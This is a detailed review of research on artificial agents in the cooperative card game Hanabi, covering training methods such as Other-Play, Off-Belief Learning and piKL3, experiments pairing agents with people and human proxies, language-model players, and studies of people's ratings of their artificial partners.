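The training program gives each player its own random relabelling of the colours at the start of every game, so a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other. If an agent uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner may receive the message as "blue". This code doesn't improve the score on average, so the agents have to find signals that work whatever the colours are called.

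Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers have no labels to coordinate on and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Adding Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The score reached 22.07 when the agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard.

Some arbitrary codes still survive Other-Play. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colours are relabelled, but a newcomer has no reason to expect it. Ranks are not interchangeable, since players must play a 1 before a 2, so Other-Play also doesn't prevent arbitrary codes based on ranks.

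The designer also has to tell the program which relabellings leave the game unchanged. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding such symmetries is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn transformations that go beyond relabelling but leave the expected score almost unchanged. Applying them to trained Hanabi agents lowered the average score only from 23.59 to 23.34.

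### Off-Belief Learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) directly control what an agent infers from its partner's moves. The agent interprets all past moves as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

Let o be everything the agent has observed, and s a complete history of the game that includes the hidden cards. Let B₀(s | o) be the probability of s if everyone had followed π₀ so far, and V₁(s) the average score from that point if everyone follows π₁. The agent then values its situation at

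V(o) = Σ B₀(s | o) V₁(s),

where the sum runs over all complete histories. It chooses moves that lead to high values.

At level 1, π₀ makes random moves. A random player does not single out cards for a reason, so the agent learns almost nothing from a hint except its content. Fukushima and colleagues point out that even a random hint gives slightly more information than its content, because the rules forbid hints that match no cards, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand.

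The agent assumes that its partner will, from now on, use the literal content of hints sensibly. This gives it a reason to offer useful hints, which it would not have if it expected the partner to move at random.

In a version of the cat-and-dog game, if Bob has learned to treat Alice's choice to signal with the light as random, he gains nothing by guessing, so he ends the game for 0.5. Alice can get 1 by ending the game herself, or 5 by removing the wall, so Off-Belief Learning agents all removed it. Agents trained to respond to a completely random partner ended the game at once, because they expected Bob to guess at random even with the wall gone.

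Hu and colleagues also prove that each π₀ leads to only one π₁. In self-play, a hint's meaning and the partner's response to it depend on each other, so several different conventions can be stable. Off-Belief Learning fixes the meaning of past moves in advance, so the best policy can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same agent.

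The proof applies only to games in which players take turns. If both players pull a lever at the same moment, there are no past moves to interpret and the method is no better than self-play. A designer can avoid this problem by treating one player as moving first and hiding that move from the other, but everyone has to use the same order.

For a game as large as Hanabi, training works like this:

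1. Train a network on games played by π₀ to guess a player's hidden cards from what that player has observed.
2. At each turn, draw an imagined hand from this network.
3. Simulate the agent's move and the partner's reply as if the hand were real, with both following the current version of π₁.
4. Adjust π₁ according to how well the simulated moves turned out.

#### The ladder of levels

The level 2 agent uses the level 1 agent as its π₀, the level 3 agent uses the level 2 agent, and so on. A level 2 agent therefore assumes that its partner has been giving useful factual hints and making sensible moves. If the partner passes up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner knows something that makes the move less attractive.

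The next table gives average scores from Hu and colleagues' experiments. The rank-hinting agent was trained with Other-Play. The colour-hinting agent received an extra reward, early in its training, for hinting colours. The human clone learned from games recorded on a public website.

| Agent | With copies | With separately trained agents of the same kind | With the rank-hinting agent | With the colour-hinting agent | With the human clone |
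|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

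The Other-Play agents had much in common and scored nearly 22 points with one another, but they scored only 4 with an agent that preferred colour hints. The level 1 agents scored almost 21 points without using any conventions. Agents at higher levels, which read more into a partner's actions, did better with the human clone, but most of that gain came from the step from level 1 to level 2.

Fukushima and colleagues used the literal calculation to check how the released agents play. The cards played by level 1 agents had an average literal chance of failure of 7.8%, and 6.3% of them failed. Level 5 agents played cards that looked much riskier on literal information, with an average chance of failure of 24.1%, but only 2.4% failed.

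In an older kind of ladder, each level is a best response to the level below over the whole game. The developers of Other-Play had tried and failed to use such a ladder in Hanabi, but Cui and colleagues got good results by training all the levels at the same time.

### Search that stays close to human play

All the training methods from the Bayesian Action Decoder to Off-Belief Learning work without human games. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) began by training a model to imitate human players, using about 240,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. The model correctly predicted 64% of human moves in new games, but averaged only 19.7 points when playing with a copy of itself.

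Their method uses search to improve on the clone without straying far from it. To estimate the value Q(a) of a move a, the program draws possible hands from a belief network and simulates how the game would continue. It then chooses moves with probability

P(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where π(a) is the clone's probability for the move and λ controls how closely the program follows the clone. A simpler version always picks the move with the highest Q(a) + λ log π(a).

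Suppose people make move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and the search scores B one point higher. The clone's log-probability for A is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. With λ = 1, the simpler version plays A because 2.2 is more than the one-point gain from B. With λ = 0.1, the difference counts for only 0.22 points, so the simpler version plays B. The program chooses a move that people almost never make only if the gain is very large.

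The full method, piKL3, has three steps:

1. **Model people of different strengths.** The program plays 250,000 games using this search with various values of λ, and a new network learns to imitate them. Depending on the setting, this network averages 21.8 to 22.7 with itself.
2. **Train a best response to that network.** A small bonus for human-like moves (λ = 0.1) settles choices between moves of nearly equal value.
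3. **Search again during the game.** The agent simulates how its moves would turn out with a human-like partner. With λ = 2, it usually follows the policy from the second step and departs from it mainly to avoid a serious mistake in an unfamiliar situation.

Ordinary best responses can learn odd moves that happen to make a clone play better but would confuse a person. The bonus in the second step addresses this problem. An agent trained without the bonus averaged 23.2 points with the original clone, which Hu and colleagues consider suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

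Generating the games for the method's first step took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. The method also needs many recordings of human play, which few games have. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* calls for methods that make good use of much less human data.

### How each agent might misread a person

Suppose a person points out a single red card to get the agent to play it. Later, they point out a 3 so that the agent will keep it, because it is the last copy. As far as the agent knows, though, the card could be a playable 3 of another colour. The table lists the mistakes that the agents' designs make likely, but none of the papers tested this scenario.

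| Agent | Assumption about the partner | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Outer and Intentional | Hints convey only their content | Waiting to play the red card until another hint gives its rank |
| Full | A hint points to a card to play if it might be playable | Playing the 3 |
| Bayesian and Simplified Action Decoder | The partner uses the same learned code | Playing or discarding an unrelated card |
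| Other-Play | The partner was trained in the same way, apart from colour labels | Keeping the red card, because these agents often use colour hints to mean "save this" |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | Past moves were random | Waiting to play the red card |
| Off-Belief, higher levels | Past moves came from the level below | Missing conventions that the lower levels never developed |
| piKL3 | The partner plays like people on one website | Misunderstanding players with different conventions |

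Inferring too much from a hint is worse than taking it too literally, because it can lose a life or discard a card the team needs, while an overly literal reading wastes turns and hint tokens. Caution is therefore sensible at first with a complete stranger, but it becomes a serious handicap if the stranger turns out to be an expert who expects the agent to act on what a hint implies.

People can also work out a partner's habits during a game and even establish new conventions. Hu and colleagues say Off-Belief Learning does not capture this. They add that people try to discard predictably, so that their partner knows which card will go next. piKL3 does not adjust to individuals either, and its developers suggest adding this ability as a next step.

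An agent can rely less on a single assumption by learning from many partners. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) describes a network trained on games played by many policies to guess hidden cards. With a policy it had never seen, its guesses were almost as accurate as those of a network trained on that policy. An agent could use such a network to interpret an unfamiliar partner's hints if some of the training policies give hints in a similar way.

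## Hanabi with human partners: scores and recorded games

Eger and colleagues ran the first large test of Hanabi agents with people, comparing the agents Outer, Intentional and Full. Volunteers from social media and board-game forums played in a web browser without knowing which agent they had. For the first game, the program gave each person a random agent and one of five fixed decks. Anyone who continued got a freshly shuffled deck and a new random agent for each later game. Most volunteers said they played board or card games very often.

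Eger and colleagues analysed partial scores from 1,211 games by 224 people. In their first games, people scored higher with Intentional than with Outer (p < .0001) or Full (p = .03), and the advantage of Full over Outer was not quite significant (p = .07). Across all games, scores with Full were clearly higher than with Outer and no longer significantly different from those with Intentional. Scores with Full rose slightly as people gained experience, while scores with Outer fell. People may have come to expect purposeful hints and then read too much into Outer's.

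The researchers released a larger dataset of 2,040 games by 228 people. Fukushima and colleagues replayed these games under strict scoring and found averages of 2.9 with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional, with Full in between. The scoring rule greatly affects the results because 57% of the games ended with the loss of the third life. Across all three agents, the average was 12.1 under partial scoring and 7.2 under strict scoring.

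### Other-Play and Cyclone

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination tested its agent with 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, in random order. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so an easy deck could not favour either agent.

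People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = .004). These averages include points from games in which the pair lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Strict scoring gives those games zero, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75 even if every other game had earned the maximum 25 points.

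The self-play agent had averaged 21 points with agents from other training runs that used the same settings, but it scored 9 with people. This confirms that a good cross-play score guarantees very little about how well an agent will play with people.

Cyclone, the agent that Kantack trained with a clone of Kantack's play, won a challenge at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in 2021. Each of 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than the average for an agent that Kantack attributes to Off-Belief Learning.

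After training with the clone, Cyclone discarded more often, probably because it judged better than its partner which cards were safe to lose. It was also less inclined than a self-play version to assume that a card was playable because a hint had singled it out, since people sometimes single out cards for other reasons. The clone modelled only one person, but training with it apparently helped Cyclone play with 21 others. However, the considerations that Cyclone weighs also came from human players, so the clone may explain only part of the benefit.

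### Human-regularised search

Hu and colleagues tested piKL3, which combines a model of human play with search, with 56 people ranging from newcomers to experts. Each person played three games in random order: one with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to a human clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. They disabled chat, gave everyone a random username and made the agents pause before moving, so that testers could not easily tell which partners were human.

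The table gives average scores under strict scoring. Testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

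Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents were better partners than the experts for this mixed group. The evidence is suggestive at best, because piKL3 led the experts by 2.6 points and the standard errors of the two averages were 1.3 and 1.5. The two agents did not differ significantly from each other.

Comparing skill levels helps separate mistakes from mismatched conventions. Experts make fewer mistakes than intermediate players, but they averaged lower scores with the best response to a clone. With one another, experts averaged 23. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts understand each other because they share a few well-known sets of conventions, and that few of these experts play on the website that supplied the agents' training games. With only 14 expert testers, the pattern could be partly due to chance.

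In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the other agent (p = .097). They reached the maximum score of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the other agent (p = .058).

Both averages are higher than those of the expert testers who played each agent only once, and piKL3's lead is smaller (1.0 point instead of 2.4). This could be because people learn an agent's habits and the weaker agent benefits more. But the two groups also differed in pay and in what they knew about their partners, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

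Hu and colleagues did not compare piKL3 with Other-Play's published result because the earlier test used partial scoring and different people. The same caution applies to ranking this section's averages across experiments.

If mismatched conventions cause much of the problem, telling people which convention an agent follows should help. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi agents trained to follow a strategy stated in ordinary language. People coordinated much better with these agents when they knew the instruction. Knowing it improves the person's model of the agent rather than the agent's model of the person.

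### The convention gap

A final score combines luck, skill and communication. To look at communication more directly, Fukushima and colleagues defined the convention gap:

convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate.

The literal chance of failure is the chance that a play fails, given only the content of the hints and the visible cards. If a player makes 100 plays that each have a 40% literal chance of failure, and 15 of them fail, the gap between the literal chance and the actual failure rate is 25 percentage points.

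Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information they produce.
- The player uses nothing except the record of the game.

Under these conditions, all deals that fit the record are equally likely, so the literal chance is the true chance. A cautious player fails less often than a reckless one, but neither can do better than the literal chance in the long run. The researchers checked this with simulated partners that met the conditions, and the gap over about 2 million plays was −0.01 points.

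A nonzero gap is therefore evidence that the partner's choices revealed something extra, if the other two conditions hold. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about never fails, so its gap is zero whatever its partner does. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level 1 Off-Belief Learning agent moved first in games with a level 5 agent, its overall gap was +0.1, but its gap on cards that no hint had pointed to was −19.5.

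The table shows the results for three kinds of pair.

| Pair | Plays | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| A person and an agent (the person's plays) | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Two rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The games between people came from hanab.live, where the community teaches a system of conventions, while the games between people and agents came from the experiment by Eger and colleagues. The two groups of people therefore differ in more than their partners, and the gap would probably be smaller for casual players.

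Fukushima and colleagues' simulated rule-based agents rarely took risks. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit. When it was not certain, the gap was −3.5 for these agents, largely because of one deliberately poor agent, compared with +45.2 for pairs of people and +25.2 for people paired with an agent.

People in human pairs played cards that looked riskier, on average, than the safest-looking option, but these cards failed less often. They failed 5.3% of the time, while the card with the lowest literal chance of failure would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. People were also more likely to play a card soon after a hint had pointed to it.

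When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, their success depended heavily on the partner. Human pairs made such plays only occasionally, and 22% failed, against a literal prediction of 69%. With an artificial partner, 84% of people's plays of such cards failed, against a prediction of 72%. This may be partly because an agent that tends to point out playable cards leaves fewer of them among the rest. People may also have relied on conventions that the agent did not follow.

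#### Differences between the three agents

The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with all three agents, but the results were very different.

| Partner | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

The contrasts with Outer held within individual participants. Among those who had played at least three games with both agents in a comparison, all 22 had a larger gap with Full than with Outer, and 20 of 21 had a larger gap with Intentional than with Outer. The difference cannot be due to better players getting the better agents, although people may have learned between games.

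#### Off-Belief Learning levels

Fukushima and colleagues also calculated the gap for Off-Belief Learning agents playing with copies of themselves. It rose from +1.6 at level 1 to +12.4 at level 2, and then more slowly to +21.7 at level 5. This fits the agents' design, in which each higher level infers more from its partner's past moves.

The researchers used only one trained agent per level, and no people took part. A large gap between two copies of an agent does not make it a good partner for people. The level 4 agent had a gap of +19.9 with its copy, but it scored far lower with a human clone than with copies.

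### Did reasoning about intentions cause the gain?

People failed about half as often with Intentional as with Outer. Agents were assigned at random, so the agent very likely caused the improvement. Intentional predicts how a person will respond to each hint, but random assignment does not show whether this reasoning about intentions or some other part of the agent was responsible.

Comparing Full with Intentional does not help much, because the two agents choose their hints in the same way. As expected, people's own plays went about equally well with both. Full's gap was 3.9 points larger when each play was weighted equally, but 0.3 points smaller when each participant was weighted equally.

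Full's plays had an average literal failure risk of 32.3%, but only 15.4% of them failed, as expected if its ability to interpret hints helped. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card that could fail. By acting on what hints implied, Full gained opportunities to play cards but also lost lives, which may be why it did not outscore Intentional.

Intentional could have improved on Outer simply by giving more relevant hints, even if it made no prediction about the person. Both agents try to point out playable cards, but Outer gives random hints when it has no suitable card to point out. Only 44% of the cards that Outer's hints pointed to were playable, compared with 59% for Intentional. When a person responded to a hint by playing a card straight away, the play failed 31% of the time after a hint from Outer and 8% of the time after one from Intentional.

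A simulation by Fukushima and colleagues shows that a gap can arise this way. They paired a partner with a rule-based agent that hints playable cards without predicting the response. The partner always plays the newest card the latest hint pointed to. Its gap was +15.5, not far below that of people with Intentional, but 31% of its plays failed, so the simple rule did not match Intentional's results with people.

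Two enthusiasts made 53% of all the human plays, while the median participant played only two games, but this matters little for the differences between agents. Without those two people, the gap was still 17.6 points larger with Full than with Outer, and 14.9 points larger with Intentional than with Outer. Weighting all participants equally gave differences of about 15 points.

The recordings are therefore good evidence that people play better with an agent that chooses its hints well, but much weaker evidence that the agent needs to reason about intentions to choose them well. Fukushima and colleagues note that testing this would require an ablation, and no one has run one on these agents with people. A useful ablation would keep Intentional's preference for playable cards but remove its prediction of what the person will do.

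### Testing agents with human proxies

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces people with four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The researchers began with clones trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. When paired with copies of themselves, these clones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games.

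The researchers therefore trained the clones further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. The resulting proxies lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of games. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of human moves in new games, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. They gave hints about as often as people do and had about as much information on the cards they played. The researchers have not yet tested the proxies in games with people.

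Developers cannot download the proxies. They register an agent and get a single run of 1,000 games through an online service, which prevents them from tuning the agent to the proxies' habits. They may train on 3,079 of the human games, 1,858 of which are two-player.

The table gives the first results under strict scoring. The maximum is 25.

| Agent | Training used human games? | Two players | Three players |
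|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone with further self-play | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-Belief Learning had the best two-player score without using any human games, which suggests that the small public collection is not enough for the human-aware methods. A best response trained to a clone of the full collection averaged 22.59, above Off-Belief Learning. The value of a human model in Hanabi seems to depend heavily on how many games it learned from. The clone of the full collection also had an advantage in this test, because the proxies had learned from the same games.

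Fictitious Co-Play, which did well with people in Overcooked, scored only 14 points. Training with self-play agents that invent arbitrary codes may be poor preparation for human players' conventions. A shortage of training partners is not an obvious explanation, since the pool contained 144. But the researchers trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, and another training run might have produced a better one.

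Other-Play's median score was 19, so many games went fairly well, but lost games scored zero and pulled its average down to 13.91.

It is unclear how closely this ranking would match one based on games with people. The proxies follow the conventions of one online community, and their policies are fixed, so they can respond to events in the current game but do not learn a partner's habits across games. In the Johns Hopkins challenge, the agent that Kantack attributes to Off-Belief Learning averaged only about 12.5 with people. The two agents may have been different versions, and the players were different, but the gap between 12.5 and 21 is a good reason to test the leading agents with people as well.

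### Language models

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. The model received a text description of the current game state and had no special training in Hanabi. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43 points with the proxies, and 9.91 when the prompt also described the hanab.live conventions. The median score was zero in both cases, so the pair lost all its lives in at least half the games.

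In three-player games, it averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, more than any other agent tested there. These results come from 100 games per condition instead of 1,000. Even so, explicitly describing the partner's conventions seems to have helped in the two-player game, much as knowing the agent's instruction helped people.

In a later, larger study, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies, with ten games for each model and team size. The best models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points under partial scoring. Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 even with a minimal prompt, while the others scored below 10.

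The researchers also tried a richer prompt with a list of the cards each player could still be holding according to the hints, some general strategy, and instructions to calculate probabilities before moving. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average from this prompt, and o4-mini gained 0.6. Nearly all the models without extended reasoning did worse with it.

The list of possible cards may not have caused the improvement. In a smaller experiment, Grok-3-mini played one five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. Removing the list from an earlier prompt raised the average score from 14.5 to 15.4. The full prompt, which restored the list and told the model to use it in calculations, averaged 16.1. These differences are small for ten games, but they suggest that a model can have accurate information about beliefs and make little use of it.

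In another version of the test, the models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew, as a person would. Scores fell by 1.2 points for o3, about 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of the game rather than in working out what a partner intends.

Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models in one team. With the note-taking prompt, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one o4-mini player with Grok-3-mini gave a score between the two. This is encouraging because self-play agents often do far worse with strangers than with copies of themselves, but the experiment covered only one pair of models. A likely reason for the result is that language models learn from human writing and so share some understanding of what a sensible hint means.

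Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on ratings of possible moves in Hanabi. Its average score rose by 7.5 points, from about 5 to within about 3 points of o4-mini's.

None of the teams in this study included a person or a human proxy. Its results are hard to compare with those of the challenge because both the partners and the scoring differed. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in this study, with a copy of itself and partial scoring, but at most 9.91 in the challenge, with a human proxy and strict scoring. The 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may play considerably better.

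## What people say about their artificial partners

A team's score does not show whether the person would want to play with the same agent again. In Overcooked, people mostly preferred the agents they scored highest with, but in Hanabi, their preferences sometimes didn't match the scores.

### Similar scores, different preferences

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its training had prepared it for unfamiliar partners.

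The 29 participants each played a practice game and then three games with each agent, without knowing which agent they had. After every game, they rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether they understood the agent's intentions. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

Scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play (p = .71), but when comparing them directly, participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about liking, trust, mutual understanding, reliability and skill. They were split only on which agent took more mental effort. Their comments suggest that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one person said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

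Three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play still gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They note that experience correlated significantly with higher scores for SmartBot (r = 0.25) but not for Other-Play (r = 0.19). These two correlations are too similar to support the explanation.

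With only 29 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in scores. It also included just one agent of each type, so people may have disliked this particular learned agent rather than learned agents in general.

### Mistaking an agent for a person

For *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Claire Liang and colleagues asked Hanabi players whether they thought their partner was human. Some had played with an agent that reasons about what hints imply. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of these players took the agent for a human, compared with 24% for a baseline built on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The figures come from 246 completed surveys.

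Reasoning about implied meaning may make an agent's play look more human. But Siu and colleagues note that this was the only significant result from the survey's subjective questions, so the survey does not show that people liked or trusted the agent more. Play can also look human without being good, as a careless beginner's often does.

### A larger study with eight agents

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested more agents and many more people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each agent did not count. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, up to $30, so they had a reason to value a partner that helped them score.

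The eight agents were:

- SmartBot and HolmesBot, which follow hand-written rules
- Other-Play and Any-Play, a related method that rewards varied play during training
- Off-Belief Learning agents from levels 1, 2 and 4
- an agent that makes random moves.

After four games with an agent, participants rated eight statements about how the games had gone. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. These six covered teamwork, whether the person and the agent understood each other's intentions, trust, predictability, and how well the team would do in a future game.

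The Off-Belief Learning agents received some of the highest ratings. This shows that people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, which the 2021 experiment had left in doubt. People also scored more with the Off-Belief Learning agents than with Other-Play or Any-Play, so ratings and scores agreed in this case.

Games between agents would have suggested the opposite. With partners built by unrelated methods, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points and Any-Play 16.1, while the three Off-Belief Learning agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8. How well an agent played with varied programs was therefore a poor predictor of both its scores and its ratings with people.

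SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the earlier findings, but it does not repeat the clear preference for SmartBot. This may be because the new group had less experience. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher out of 7, and novices in the 2021 experiment had also rated the two agents similarly.

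The study did not include piKL3 or any other agent trained on human games because their developers had not released them, so it gives no evidence about whether people like human-aware agents.

### What correlations across eight agents can show

Siu and colleagues looked for properties that developers could measure without human players and that would predict how people rate an agent. They had the agents play 125 games with one another in each pairing and measured how each agent behaved. The table shows how some of these measurements, and the score in the games with people, correlated with the teamwork rating.

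| Measurement | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with agents built by other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known not to fit | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

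The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the measurement. For the score with the person, that share is about 12% with all the agents included and 4% without the random agent. When the random agent is excluded, ten extra points in the game are associated with only about two extra points of teamwork rating.

Siu and colleagues emphasise that an agent's scores with other agents can predict a person's rating of it better than its score with that person. But the score with the person came from just a few games and depended partly on luck and on the person's own skill. The agent's score with a copy of itself was averaged over many games, so luck had little effect on it. A fairer comparison would use each agent's average score with people. When the random agent was excluded, the score with a copy predicted ratings slightly less well than the score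 with the person.

The table also shows how much the results depend on individual agents. With all eight agents included, playing cards known not to fit seems to go with *better* ratings. The relationship almost disappears without the random agent, and the correlation is −0.16 when HolmesBot is also left out. The researchers attribute this to these two agents usually losing so early that they have little chance to learn that a card does not fit and then play it anyway.

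#### The cost of a blunder

A player who discards a card that hints have already shown to be playable wastes a point. Among the seven non-random agents, an agent that makes this blunder one percentage point more often tends to be rated about 9 points lower, which is a quarter of the scale.

None of these seven agents blundered that often, though. Their rates ran from almost zero to 0.5% of turns, and the fitted line falls by about 4.5 points over that range. Playing cards that are known to be playable goes with a rise of only 0.64 points per percentage point, but the agents' rates for this habit ran from 6.7% to 13.1%, which corresponds to about 4 points. The two habits therefore account for similar differences between the agents. Siu and colleagues suggest that blunders have the steeper slope because people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones, but the slope is also steep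 because blunders are so rare.

Participants could click a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. These clicks are better evidence about blunders than a correlation between agents, because they connect a person's reaction to a particular move. Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13% were for a card known to be playable. Of those that followed a play, 43% were for a card known not to fit. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such moves people let pass without a click.

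People's dislike of Other-Play and Any-Play probably wasn't caused by these agents playing cards known not to fit, although the researchers suggest it might have been. In games between agents, these two played such cards on 1.2% of turns, but the level 2 and level 4 Off-Belief Learning agents did so on 1.0% and received much better ratings.

#### Many people, few agents

The reported p-values match a calculation that treats all 482 ratings as independent. But every rating of an agent is paired with the same measurement of that agent's behaviour, so there are only eight different values to compare. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise, but the researchers would need more agents to find out which properties matter.

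The three Off-Belief Learning agents also share a training method, so anything else they share will appear to be linked to high ratings. Many of the measurements correlate with one another, and the researchers could not reliably separate their effects by putting them all in one statistical model. Finally, they added some agents late in the study, so differences between early and late participants could have affected the comparison.

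The correlations are useful for choosing what to test next. To find out whether blunders lower ratings, researchers could give some participants an agent that occasionally blunders and others the same agent with a filter that blocks those moves. Siu and colleagues proposed such a filter in 2021.

### A scale for perceived cooperativity

Researchers often write their own survey questions, which makes ratings hard to compare between studies. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires that others can reuse. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers the partner's abilities and behaviour, and the Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the two worked as a team. Both have versions for human and artificial partners.

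Researchers tested questionnaires with 94 students who played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow. After both games with a partner, the students found out whether that partner was human, and then they filled in the questionnaires.

The table gives average answers to some of the statements, from 1 for complete disagreement to 6 for complete agreement.

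| Statement about the partner | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could use information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| It was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| It knew enough of my goals to collaborate | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| It could detect difficulties | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Its reactions were predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Average for the whole scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

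People rated the rule-based agent much closer to the human partner than to the learned agent, and found it just as predictable as a person. The human partner scored slightly but significantly higher on the whole scale (p = .02), but people's knowledge that this partner was human may have contributed to the difference.

Rainbow's developers had trained it with Piers as its only partner, so it was likely to play badly with people, and its low ratings are not evidence against learned agents in general. Attig and colleagues chose the three partners because they expected large differences, which is sensible for testing whether a questionnaire can detect them. They have not yet compared the answers with game scores, so their experiment cannot show whether the two diverge.

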